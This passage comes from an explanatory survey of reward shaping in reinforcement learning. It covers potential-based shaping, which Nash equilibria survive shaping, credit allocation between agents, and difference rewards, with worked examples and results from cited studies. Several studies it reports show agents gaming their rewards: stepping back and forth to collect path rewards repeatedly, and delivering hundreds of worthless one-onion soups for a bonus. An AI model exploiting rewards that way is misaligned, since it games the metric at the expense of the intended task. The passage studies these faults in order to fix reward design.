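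Wiewiora proves this equivalence for Q-learning, a relative of SARSA whose updates use the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, and notes that the result extends to SARSA and to eligibility traces. If the estimates fit in a table, the designer can write the potential into the table's initial values instead of changing the reward. Setting a neural network's initial outputs precisely is difficult, so shaping is more practical there. The equivalence doesn't hold for potentials that change during training, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks.

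### Faster learning is not guaranteed

The equivalence shows why a safe potential can still slow learning. A poor potential can have the same effect as initial estimates that are too low, and an agent with such estimates may repeat the first mediocre action it tries instead of exploring. Wiewiora notes that this agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal at all.

Even the ideal potential, Φ = V\*, can fail. In the parts task, it makes placing, mounting and delivering each earn exactly 0 and every other action earn less, which should make the right action easy to recognise. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested this potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose estimates all started at −1 or all at 1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 improved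 quickly but took much longer to become reliable. For them, an untried action had the same estimate as the best action, 0.

The failure at −1 follows from the first update. If all estimates start at Q_init, an action's estimate rises when its reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init. If the robots start with estimates of −20, this threshold is −2. Waiting in state 0 earns −1.62 under the ideal potential, so its estimate rises and the robots tend to wait again.

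Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except terminal states. This shifts all the shaping rewards before the final step by the same amount, so the designer can match them to the initial estimates. In their experiments with a reward only at the goal, they tested three initial values, and for each one only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, the required shift made the potentials strongly negative, so returning to zero at the end produced a large positive reward. Some agents kept going back to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode.

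In another experiment, a neural network was trained to balance a pole on a cart. Shifting the potential in the wrong direction left performance close to zero throughout, although the agent without shaping learned well. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, but not that an imperfect learner will find it.

Even a step forward can earn a negative shaping reward if the potential rises too little. With a potential of 10 on the counter, mounting earns a positive shaping reward only if the next potential is above 10 / 0.9 = 11.1. If the designer sets it to 11, mounting earns −0.1. Mounting is still the best action, but at first the robots receive a penalty for it. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large enough to earn a positive reward.

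### Recasting any reward as a potential

Designers often know which actions they want to encourage but not how much each state is worth. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any such reward, here called R†, into a potential. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second value function Φ(s, a) from the negative of the designer's reward. Once this has settled, it satisfies

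Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ at the next state and action)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a) on average, so the agent receives roughly the reward the designer wanted, as a difference between potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this would preserve the optimal policy if Φ started at zero.

One test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When this reward was added directly, the agent found a loop and got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. With the converted reward, it learned faster than without shaping. The method also did best in a pole-balancing task.

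If the converted reward equals the designer's reward on average, it should create much the same incentives, including the harmful ones, which is reason to suspect the proof even before checking it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) identifies the error in the original proof. When the agent chooses an action at time t, the telescoping sum leaves −Φₜ(s, a), which depends on the current potential, but the original proof used the initial potential. Starting the potential at zero therefore keeps this term from affecting only the first choice. Later, the term differs between actions and can change which one looks best.

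The counterexample is a grid of four squares. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser gives 1 for moving away from it. The agent with the converted reward never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method by adding the current Φₜ(s, a) back whenever the agent chose an action. The agent then overcame the bad advice, but good advice made it learn more slowly than no advice. Following good advice makes Φ more negative, so adding the latest Φ biases the agent against the actions that the adviser recommends.

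In their alternative, the agent learns its action values from the task reward alone. The advice influences only its choice of actions, and that influence fades to zero over a set number of episodes. This worked with both good and bad advice in the small grid. But the best fading time was 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad, so choosing it well requires some idea of how good the advice is.

### Rewards that depend on history

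Many exploration bonuses depend on what an agent has done before. A novelty bonus, for instance, shrinks as a state becomes familiar. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the theorem to such rewards. They allow the potential to depend on anything, including the whole training history, provided that the expected value of

γ^(N − t) Φ_N − Φₜ

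doesn't depend on the action chosen at time t. Zero potential at the endings is one way to meet this condition, but the two terms can also depend on the action if their effects cancel.

One of their methods gives bonuses as usual and subtracts their discounted total at the last step. *ELLA* does this after a success, but this method also does it after a failure, so no episode ends with a net gain from bonuses. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. Both versions require that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions.

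Forbes and colleagues consider the late deduction an advantage, because the agent takes a long time to discover that the bonuses are worthless, and until then the bonuses encourage it to explore. However, the agent may learn to regard states near the end of an episode as bad, since the whole deduction occurs there. Subtracting the average bonus from each bonus reduces this effect. In two small grid environments, the methods kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes shortened training.

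The value of such a guarantee depends on the potential's inputs. Bahrpeyma notes that if the potential depends on time or visit counts, the theorem applies once the state includes that information, just as a one-time bonus requires a flag in the state. If the potential depends on the learner's estimates, the state would have to include the learner as well. A proof about this larger system doesn't show that the original task's optimal policies stay the same.

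*Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which agents rarely score without an exploration bonus, was a harder test. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that neither the deduction methods nor the fading method of Behboudian and colleagues outperformed the ordinary bonus, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best actions unchanged. The paper's new method adjusts the bonus only when it would change which actions are best, and only enough to prevent that. This method did outperform the ordinary bonus.

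They also prove that some rewards of this kind preserve the optimal policies even though no potential satisfying the 2024 condition can produce those rewards. This is consistent with the converse, because the method uses information about the particular task. To decide when to intervene, it needs the value of each action under the task reward and under the bonus. In practice, these values are estimates from neural networks that are still learning, so errors can let a harmful bonus through.

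## Which joint behaviours stay stable under shaping

When agents learn separately, the guarantee has to be about Nash equilibria instead of a single best policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved the same result differently in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Both works use stochastic games, in which the agents share states and transitions but each has its own reward.

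### Why every equilibrium survives

Shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when each agent i receives a shaping reward of γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) from its own potential Φᵢ. If the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces a single-agent task in which those agents are part of the environment. As in any single-agent task, shaping changes its return by −Φᵢ(s₀) whichever policy it follows, so its best responses stay the same. In a Nash equilibrium every agent plays a best response, so the equilibria stay the same too. One agent's shaping reward doesn't enter another agent's return, so this holds however many agents receive shaping and whether or not their potentials agree.

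The guarantee covers bad equilibria too. In the parts task, suppose each robot receives shaping from the potential 0, 10, 15, 0, and both wait forever. If the supplier alone places the part, the assembler keeps waiting and the supplier's shaping rewards add up to 0, so waiting is still an equilibrium from state 0. (Lu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which no agent may gain by deviating from any state. This excludes the waiting routine, because an assembler that finds a part on the counter gains by mounting it.)

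Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the equilibrium policy in some game. Only one player's actions matter in their counterexample, so it is essentially the single-agent converse. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example that needs two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, the game changes and mutual cooperation becomes its only equilibrium, which may be what the designer wants.

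### The door game

Two agents stand in a hall with two corridors. In the first step, each enters the left or right corridor. In the second, each walks through the door at the end, and the game finishes. Each agent receives 10 if both leave by the left door, 6 if both leave by the right door, and nothing if they use different doors.

Meeting at the left door and meeting at the right door are both equilibria. An agent at the right door would prefer that both had gone left, but it gains nothing by going left alone. Its best choice depends on how likely its partner is to go left. The two doors give the same expected reward when that probability is 3/8, since 10 × 3/8 = 6 × 5/8. Agents that start by choosing at random go left half the time, which is above 3/8, so they tend to learn to meet at the left door.

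Suppose each agent has a potential of 10 while it is in the right corridor and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, entering the corridor adds 9 to the agent's reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. The table compares one agent's return at the start of the game under this design and under one that gives each agent a bonus of 12 for reaching the right door.

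| Reward design | Both left | Both right | Left alone | Right alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 9 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential of 10 in the right corridor | 9 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 12 at the right door | 9 | 16.2 | 0 | 10.8 |

The potential changes none of these returns, but it can change what the agents learn. If all their estimates start at 0, they learn about the 9 sooner than the loss that follows, so both enter the right corridor more often in the meantime. Once each goes right more than 5/8 of the time, right really is the better choice, and they have no reason to switch back when their estimates become accurate. A potential in the left corridor would steer them to the left door in the same way.

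Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to starting with higher value estimates, even when several agents are learning. A single agent can eventually correct wrong initial estimates and find the optimal policy, but in a group, the same estimates can determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

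A large enough bonus for using the right door removes the better equilibrium, in which both agents go left. If its partner goes left, an agent earns 10 by going left and the bonus b by going right. When b exceeds 10, each agent does better by going right whatever its partner does, so both go right and collect a task reward of 6 instead of 10. Offering the bonus to only one agent has the same effect, because the other's best response is to follow.

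A smaller bonus preserves both equilibria but changes the threshold between them. Going left is better only if the partner goes left with a probability above (6 + b)/16. This threshold is one half at b = 2, so with any larger bonus, agents that start at random tend towards the right door.

A designer can also remove equilibria on purpose, though not with potential-based shaping. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) studies how to change the rewards of a two-player zero-sum game so that a chosen joint policy becomes the only equilibrium.

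### Testing which equilibrium agents learn

Devlin tested the selection effect in a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, with a reward of 5, and a risky room. In the room, each agent picks one of two actions. If their actions match, they receive 10, and if not, they lose 10. The safe route and matching are both equilibria, but mismatching is not, because the first agent would do better to take the safe route.

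Each design had 100 runs of 500 episodes. Without shaping, fewer than 10% of runs ended with the agents matching in the risky room. A potential that rose along the path to a match made this outcome much more common. When the potential rose along the safe route instead, the agents always settled for the reward of 5.

A third potential was deliberately bad, with its highest value at the mismatch. Agents with this potential learned to match more often than those with the helpful one. Devlin attributes this to the bad potential drawing them into the risky room, where they had more chances to discover that matching was rewarded. So even a designer who knows which equilibrium is best may find it hard to predict which potential will lead agents there.

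The experiment also tested potentials that change during training. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko had extended the equilibrium result to such potentials, under the same timing rule as for a single agent. Devlin drew potentials at random between 0 and 50 throughout training, so they never converged. These agents also learned to match more often than agents without shaping. No group in any of the tests settled on mismatching, even in a further test where the random potentials strongly favoured it.

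### KeepAway

The effect also appeared in KeepAway, a training task from simulated robot soccer. Keepers try to hold on to the ball in a small area while takers, who have one player fewer, try to win it. In Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, and in Devlin's longer account, the takers learned separately by SARSA against keepers with fixed, hand-written behaviour. Every 15 simulation cycles, each taker chose between tackling the keeper with the ball and marking another keeper. The takers received a reward of −1 for every cycle the keepers held the ball and 10 for winning it.

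Devlin compared four designs for the takers, one without shaping and three with it. The first shaped design used a potential that rose as the takers spread out. The second gave potentials to actions as well as states, to encourage one taker to tackle and the other to mark. The third combined the two. All four designs had 30 runs for each pitch size. The table shows the results late in training, where better means winning the ball sooner.

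| Takers v keepers | Pitch (metres) | Shaped takers compared with unshaped takers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 v 3 | 20 × 20, 30 × 30 | no significant difference |
| 2 v 3 | 40 × 40 | worse (p < 0.005) |
| 2 v 3 | 50 × 50 | no significant difference |
| 3 v 4 | 40 × 40 | better with spreading (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸) |
| 3 v 4 | 50 × 50 | better with all three designs (p < 0.03) |
| 4 v 5 | 40 × 40 | better with spreading (p = 0.007) |
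| 4 v 5 | 50 × 50 | better with spreading (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵) |

On the 40-metre pitch with two takers, the shaped teams started out better, but the unshaped team caught up after two hours of training and was ahead after eight hours. On the 50-metre pitch, the shaped teams kept their lead for about eight hours before the unshaped team drew level. A designer who stopped training after an hour would have preferred shaping on both pitches.

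The advice about roles scaled badly because it was designed for two takers. With more takers, it encouraged several of them to mark a keeper but did not specify which one, and they kept switching between keepers.

In a separate experiment, three keepers played against two hand-written takers and learned where to move when they didn't have the ball. Shaping with a potential equal to the sum of the distances from the keeper nearest the ball to its two teammates helped them keep the ball longer. The improvement was clear with one description of the state (p = 10⁻⁸) but uncertain with another (p = 0.07).

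Devlin attributes the differences in final performance to teams reaching different equilibria. The experiments are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they measured how long the keepers held the ball, not whether any player could gain by changing its policy. Some teams may not have reached an equilibrium at all. Devlin also ran many separate pairwise tests and acknowledges that a joint analysis of the designs might have been more suitable. Running so many tests makes the weaker results less certain but can hardly explain the strongest ones.

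### What the theorem assumes

The single-agent conditions on discounting, bounds and endings apply to every agent's potential. If actions take different lengths of time, as they do in KeepAway, the discount for an action that lasts k time units must be γᵏ instead of γ.

A potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode can remove an equilibrium. In the door game, suppose a program leaves a potential of P at the right door. The last step then earns an extra 0.9P, like a bonus for reaching that door. If P is above 11.1, the extra reward exceeds 10 and removes the left equilibrium. Discounting may make such an error negligible in long episodes with γ below 1, but it doesn't shrink the error when γ = 1, as in the KeepAway experiments.

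Devlin notes that the proof also works when potentials depend on an agent's observations instead of the whole state, because the terms cancel along any sequence of observations. Shaping then preserves the equilibria of the game with limited information. A training program can also compute the potential from facts that an agent can't observe, but this makes the agent's rewards harder to interpret. For example, an assembler that can't observe the counter would receive 9 whenever the supplier placed a part, without observing the cause.

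The theorem does not guarantee that learners will reach an equilibrium, let alone a good one. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) points to the same gap in results about a common family of learning methods. Those results show that agents will reach a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it, but not which equilibrium they will reach from an arbitrary start.

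Agents can easily settle on the worse of two stable joint behaviours. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained pairs of language model agents on a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both pursue a stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. In 90% of the ordinary runs, both learned to hunt hare, and the average reward was 1.30 per step. When one agent learned to influence how its partner learned, the pairs consistently hunted stag and earned about 3.96 per step. Opponent shaping is separate from reward shaping, but it also addresses the problem of which stable behaviour agents learn.

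### Recent work that relies on the guarantee

Researchers have since used the theorem to justify potentials that no designer could check by hand. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of eleven in a football simulator that rewarded only goals. The potential came from a model that scores how well a picture of the pitch fits a written instruction. A second model selected a new instruction every 50 rounds of training.

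Against the harder opponent, teams without this guidance stopped improving after about 15 million steps. One player dribbled towards the goal while the others gathered near the edges of the pitch. Teams with a simpler potential, based on how dangerous each position is in real matches, also stopped improving. Teams trained with the new method won more often. When Ma and colleagues kept a single instruction throughout, the team played in that style. An instruction to attack, for example, produced more shots. A potential can thus strongly influence which behaviour a team learns, even if it does not change the equilibria.

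*MARS-RA* (2026) turns changing estimates of each agent's contribution into potentials that equal zero at the end. It uses the formula from the 2012 result. But it also cites Harutyunyan and colleagues' claim that any reward can safely be turned into a changing potential, a claim Behboudian and colleagues refuted in 2020.

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) tested how much an ordinary potential helps in larger groups. Agents had to reach a series of destinations on a crowded grid, and they received the reward for following their planned paths only once every 20 steps. The potential was based on an agent's distance from its destination. With 8 agents, it raised the average reward from 1,115 to 1,414. With 32, it raised the average only from 1,023 to 1,077. The potential may have helped less in the larger group because distance gives an agent no information about how to avoid the others.

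Abboud and Gal's own method replaces the task reward with a learned one. They prove that this preserves the equilibria if the new reward ranks every possible course of events for an agent, with its partners' behaviour held fixed, in the same order as the old one. The proof assumes a task without chance events, and a learned reward can only approximate the required ranking. Agents trained this way collected about 2,100 in all three group sizes.

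However, the agents hardly ever reached their destinations, with whole teams managing between about 0.5 and 2.6 arrivals per 256-step episode. They had found that they could earn the task reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth over a point on their path. With much more exploration, teams of 32 reached about 30 destinations per episode, though one of the two teams of 8 still reached only about one. Agents could already gain from this loop under the original task reward, so even a perfect guarantee about equilibria would not have removed it.

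## Which agent is paid for a subgoal

The equilibrium theorem allows every agent to have its own potential, so it does not determine the credit allocation, or which agents should receive the reward for a subgoal. A designer can reward only the agent that completes the subgoal, divide the reward equally, or give each agent a reward equal to its marginal contribution, which is the amount the team would lose without that agent.

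In the parts task, the productive routine is worth 16.2 from state 0. The table shows the reward each rule would give the two robots for the delivery.

| Rule | Supplier | Assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Only the acting agent | 0 | 16.2 |
| Equal shares | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Marginal contribution | 16.2 | 16.2 |

If only the acting agent is rewarded, the supplier gets no reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to put down the part. A separate bonus for placing the part would give it a reason, but the supplier would still lose nothing by delaying the delivery. If the bonus were repeatable, however small, the supplier would gain by repeatedly taking the part back and placing it again before the assembler mounts it. Splitting the reward equally gives both robots a reason to complete the delivery. If each robot is instead rewarded for its marginal contribution, the rewards add up to 32.4, more than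 the value of the delivery, because neither robot can deliver without the other. This does no harm in training, where the rewards are only signals.

### The same bonuses with different recipients

Urgun and Gungor compared the first two rules in Forced Coordination, where one chef (the supplier) has the ingredients and the other (the cook) has the pots. The simulator's built-in bonuses go only to the chef who performs the rewarded action. A second version shared the same bonuses between the chefs. Teams earned an average task reward of 65.6 per episode (about three soups) with shared bonuses and 0.4 (about one soup in 50 episodes) with the built-in allocation. Sharing did better in all five pairs of training runs.

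Each chef also received half of the reward for each delivery, so the supplier gained from every finished soup. But untrained chefs almost never finish one. Until they do, the cook receives a bonus for putting an onion in the pot, while the supplier receives nothing for providing it.

The parts task shows the same effect. Suppose mounting the part earns a bonus of 6. If the assembler receives all of it, placing the part earns the supplier nothing until the robots start making deliveries. If the supplier receives 1.5 of the 6, placing the part is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 to it as soon as the assembler has learned to mount.

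Urgun and Gungor used exactly this split in a second test, which started from the best reward they had found. For placing ingredients, chef i received

3ℓᵢ + 1.5(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

where ℓᵢ is 1 when chef i puts a useful ingredient in a pot and 0 otherwise. Each placement by the cook therefore earned the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5. In the control condition, the cook received all 6. The average task reward fell from about 68 to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, because the supplier stopped providing ingredients. To confirm that the team's total shaping reward was the same under both rules, they recalculated it for all 120,000 transitions in the final evaluation. They had also fixed the rule for the control before seeing any final results.

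### 407 worthless soups

Another fault of the built-in bonuses was that a chef earned 5 for lifting a cooked soup out of the pot even if the recipe was wrong and the soup was worth nothing. In 150 test episodes, chefs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups, all of them worthless, and 386 of those soups contained a single onion.

The bonus amounts help to explain this. If we ignore discounting and the extra time and dishes, a cook earns 24 from three onions with either recipe. Three one-onion soups earn 3 × 3 for placing the onions and 3 × 5 for collecting the soups. One proper soup earns 9 for the onions, 5 for collecting it and 10 as the cook's half of the delivery reward. Sharing the bonuses made the chefs cooperate, but those teams still delivered 1.2 worthless soups per episode.

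Urgun and Gungor wanted to detect such faults directly from the reward. For each task they wrote a diagnostic module, which they fixed before the search for a better reward began. It places an agent in a situation where it could make a known mistake and computes a gap:

gap = reward for the mistake − reward for staying in place

A positive gap means the reward favours the mistake. The module also measures how the reward divides credit between the agents. A language model receives these measurements and rewrites the reward, which is a short program. Urgun and Gungor then chose between the candidate rewards by training teams with them.

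The table follows the repair in Forced Coordination. Each task reward comes from a single training run.

| Version of the reward | Gap for cooking an incomplete soup | Gap for collecting a worthless soup | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for both mistakes | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for placing ingredients added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
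| Gap for collecting corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Credit to the supplier for a valid soup added | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Penalising both mistakes stopped the worthless soups, but the chefs then delivered nothing. They began to succeed only when the supplier received a share of the credit for placing ingredients. That version also added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early, so the control with the 6-point bonus, rather than the jump to 110.7, isolates the effect of sharing.

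### How much the repair improved

Urgun and Gungor tested the final reward by training five new teams with it. They compared it with a hand-designed reward and with the rewards from two other searches that used the same language model. One search followed the pattern of Eureka, an earlier system for writing rewards. The other gave the model the same tools but not the diagnostic module. Each search could use as much training as six full runs.

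| Reward used in training | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model without the module | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with the module | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The 87.2 in Forced Coordination is well below the 128.7 from the search, as expected, because picking the best of several single runs tends to pick a lucky one. The advantage over the hand-designed reward is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −8.8 to 50.3. With twice the training, the repaired reward reached 168.0 and the Eureka pattern 163.1. The evidence about allocation is much stronger, since giving the hand-designed bonuses only to the acting chef lowered the result by 65.2, with an interval from 40.9 to 91.6.

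In Asymmetric Advantages, the module made little difference because the language model added rewards and penalties for the recipe even without the module. In foraging, the module found a conflict between the agents' own rewards and the team's needs. The hand-designed reward rewarded each agent for approaching its own nearest food, even if this took the team away from the food they were supposed to lift together. Such moves earned 0.056 on average, while progress towards the common target earned 0.031. With the repaired reward, these amounts were −0.010 and 0.086. Teams trained with it collected all the food in 75.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for the hand-designed reward.

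The study used five training runs per condition, two agents and one language model. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once per condition, so a repeated search might produce a better or worse reward. The module has to be designed for each task, so someone must suspect a mistake before the module can measure it.

### When allocation has no effect

These results depend on the learner keeping the agents' rewards separate. Many methods for cooperative tasks add the rewards together and train the team to maximise the sum. For such a learner, giving 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier is the same as giving 6 to the cook and 0 to the supplier. The sum is 6 at the same time step in both cases, so every joint policy has the same return under either split.

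Moving the bonus from one agent to another also has no effect on a central planner that maximises the team's total reward. The designer still has to choose the size and timing of the bonus.

The learner then has to work out which agents' actions mattered. Two well-known methods, VDN and QMIX, do this by combining one value per agent into a team action value. They require that the team's value never fall when an agent's value rises. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, notes that this restriction limits which team values they can represent.

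### The difference reward

Giving every agent the team's total reward works less well as the team grows. Suppose a factory runs 101 copies of the parts task and every robot receives the factory's total. A supplier that does its job adds 16.2 to that total. If each of the other 100 pairs independently succeeds half the time, their combined reward has a standard deviation of 8.1 × √100 = 81, five times the supplier's effect. The supplier would need many episodes to learn that placing the part helps.

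Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare this to stock options, which give employees an interest in the company's success but motivate them less in a large company, where they can hardly see their own effect on the share price. Their solution was to pay each agent a difference:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here z describes what all the agents do, G is the team's value, and z₋ᵢ is everything agent i does not control. The default cᵢ replaces what agent i did. It can be a fixed action, such as waiting, or the agent's absence. Wolpert and Tumer named this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film, and later work calls it the difference reward.

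In the parts task, G(z) is 16.2 if both robots follow the productive routine. Without the supplier, the part never reaches the counter and the value is 0, so the supplier's difference reward is 16.2. In the factory with 101 pairs, the other pairs' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves 16.2 if the supplier does its job and 0 if it doesn't.

The result depends on the default. If the supplier waits for only one step and then does its job, the team's value is 14.58, and the difference is 1.62. This difference measures the value of a single action, which the supplier needs in order to choose between placing and waiting.

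The supplier's credit also depends on whether the designer compares whole returns or immediate rewards. In state 0, placing and waiting both earn an immediate reward of 0. When the assembler delivers, the reward is 20 whatever the supplier does at that step. The supplier's difference in immediate reward is therefore zero at every step, even though the team can't succeed without the supplier.

Wolpert and Tumer also considered subtracting the average result over the agent's possible actions. If the supplier in state 0 places the part half the time, and both robots play well afterwards, the average is (16.2 + 14.58) / 2 = 15.39. Placing is then worth 0.81 and waiting −0.81. This average depends on the agent's current policy, so it changes as the agent learns. A simpler method replaces the agent's action with a fixed average action, and Wolpert and Tumer report that this almost always worked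 better than removing the agent.

### Alignment and sensitivity

Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, set out two properties that an agent's private evaluation function should have. The first is alignment with the team's value, which they call factoredness. If only agent i's behaviour differs between z and z′, its private evaluation gᵢ must rank them as the team's value does:

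gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

The difference reward has this property because the subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's behaviour. It is the same for z and z′, so Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′).

The second property, learnability, is how sensitive an agent's reward is to its own actions compared with the actions of others. The team's value, used as each agent's reward, is perfectly aligned but becomes less learnable as the team grows. A selfish reward, which ignores the other agents, is highly learnable but may not be aligned.

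Agogino and Tumer compared the three rewards in a simulation where rovers observed points of interest on a plane. Only the closest observation of each point counted towards the team's score, so a second rover at the same point might add nothing. With ten rovers and fixed points, selfish rovers soon stopped improving, while rovers that received the team's score learned more slowly but eventually overtook them. Rovers with difference rewards did best by a wide margin, and they also did best when thirty rovers faced a new arrangement of points in every episode. Selfish rovers did especially badly in that second test, probably because they crowded around valuable points that others were already observing.

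The argument for alignment compares complete outcomes, so it can fail if a learner adds up differences in immediate rewards over time. In the parts task, for example, suppose the assembler is ready to mount and deliver, but the supplier waits forever. Under the task reward this is not an equilibrium, because the supplier would gain by placing the part. With difference rewards computed at each step, the supplier earns 0 whatever it does, so waiting becomes an equilibrium.

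### When the partner isn't ready

Even a difference in whole returns can be uninformative early in training. If the assembler always waits, the team earns 0 whether or not the supplier places the part, so the supplier's difference reward is 0. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, describe this as the main weakness of difference rewards in tasks where several agents must act together. They build on an earlier method, D++, which asks how much the team's value would rise if n imagined partners joined the agent:

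D++(i, n) = [ G(with n more partners) − G(z) ] / n

If the supplier has placed the part and the designer imagines a capable assembler beside it, the team's value rises from 0 to 16.2, so the supplier receives 16.2. But the original D++ adds hypothetical copies of the agent itself, and a second supplier can't mount the part.

Dixit and colleagues let each agent learn which types of partner tend to produce a reward. In their version of the rover task, each point required three observers of particular types. Agents using this method scored over 40% more than agents that imagined partners at random. However, the imagined reward no longer matches what the team earned. Like an event bonus, it goes to the supplier for placing a part even if no assembler comes.

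### Difference rewards with potentials

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways to combine difference rewards with potentials. Counterfactual as Potential, or CaP, uses the team's performance without agent i as that agent's potential:

G + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), where Φᵢ(s) = G(s₋ᵢ)

The agents thus keep the task reward, and the shaping leaves its Nash equilibria unchanged. No one has to design a potential by hand. The other method, DRiP, adds an ordinary hand-designed potential to a difference reward:

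G − G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This preserves the equilibria of the difference reward, which may differ from those of the task reward. Devlin and colleagues point out that the converse of the potential theorem implies there must be a task where they differ, and the waiting supplier is an example. Bahrpeyma writes that combining the two techniques can speed up learning without changing the equilibria, but this is true of CaP and not always of DRiP.

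CaP gives an appealing result in the parts task if we measure performance by the value of each state. Without the supplier, the assembler can earn nothing from state 0, but it can earn 18 from state 1 and 20 from state 2. If the supplier's potential is set to these values, it receives 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 for placing the part, 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0 when the assembler mounts it, and 20 − 20 = 0 on delivery. The supplier is rewarded for its whole contribution as soon as it places the part, but the designer has to know the values and assume a capable assembler.

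Devlin and colleagues tested both methods on a beach with five sections and 100 visitors. A section with x visitors scored x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven visitors. The best arrangement puts seven visitors in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, for a total of about 10.3. Spreading everyone evenly scores only 5.7.

Selfish rewards, which give each agent its own section's score, make the best arrangement unstable. An agent can raise its reward from 0.002 to 2.55 by leaving the crowd of 72 for a section with seven visitors, but the team's total falls by about 0.02. With a difference reward, the same move would lower the agent's reward from −0.0003 to −0.024, so it does better to stay.

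In the one-step version, agents learned poorly from selfish rewards, better from the team's score and better still from difference rewards. DRiP did best and settled 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone, but the designer had supplied much of the solution by specifying in its potential which section each agent should choose. CaP did better than the team's score alone but worse than the team's score with this potential. When the task lasted five steps, CaP did better than both. A potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final scores, whether it was added to difference rewards or to the team's score.

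Difference rewards did not help in a second task, in which four agents had to observe four points on a grid. Selfish agents did as well as agents with difference rewards on a 10-by-10 grid and better on a 100-by-100 grid. Devlin and colleagues suggest that selfish agents were less likely to get in each other's way in this task. Adding a potential that rewarded moving away from the centre raised the result for difference rewards by 196% on the large grid, and DRiP again did best.

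A simpler combination gives every agent the task reward and a potential for its own part of the work. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for teams that earn a reward only when every agent has completed its assigned task. Tests without the potentials showed they were crucial for learning the best policies. In Forced Coordination, this approach would help only if the designer treated supplying an onion as a separate task.

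### Estimating contributions

Computing a difference reward exactly requires knowing what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. A program can reset a simulator to the same state and run it again, but Huang notes that this becomes impractical when there are many states. A common alternative, COMA, trains a neural network called a critic to predict the team's value for any joint action. It then takes the prediction for the actions the agents took and subtracts the average prediction over all the actions one agent could have taken, weighted by how likely that agent was to take each one.

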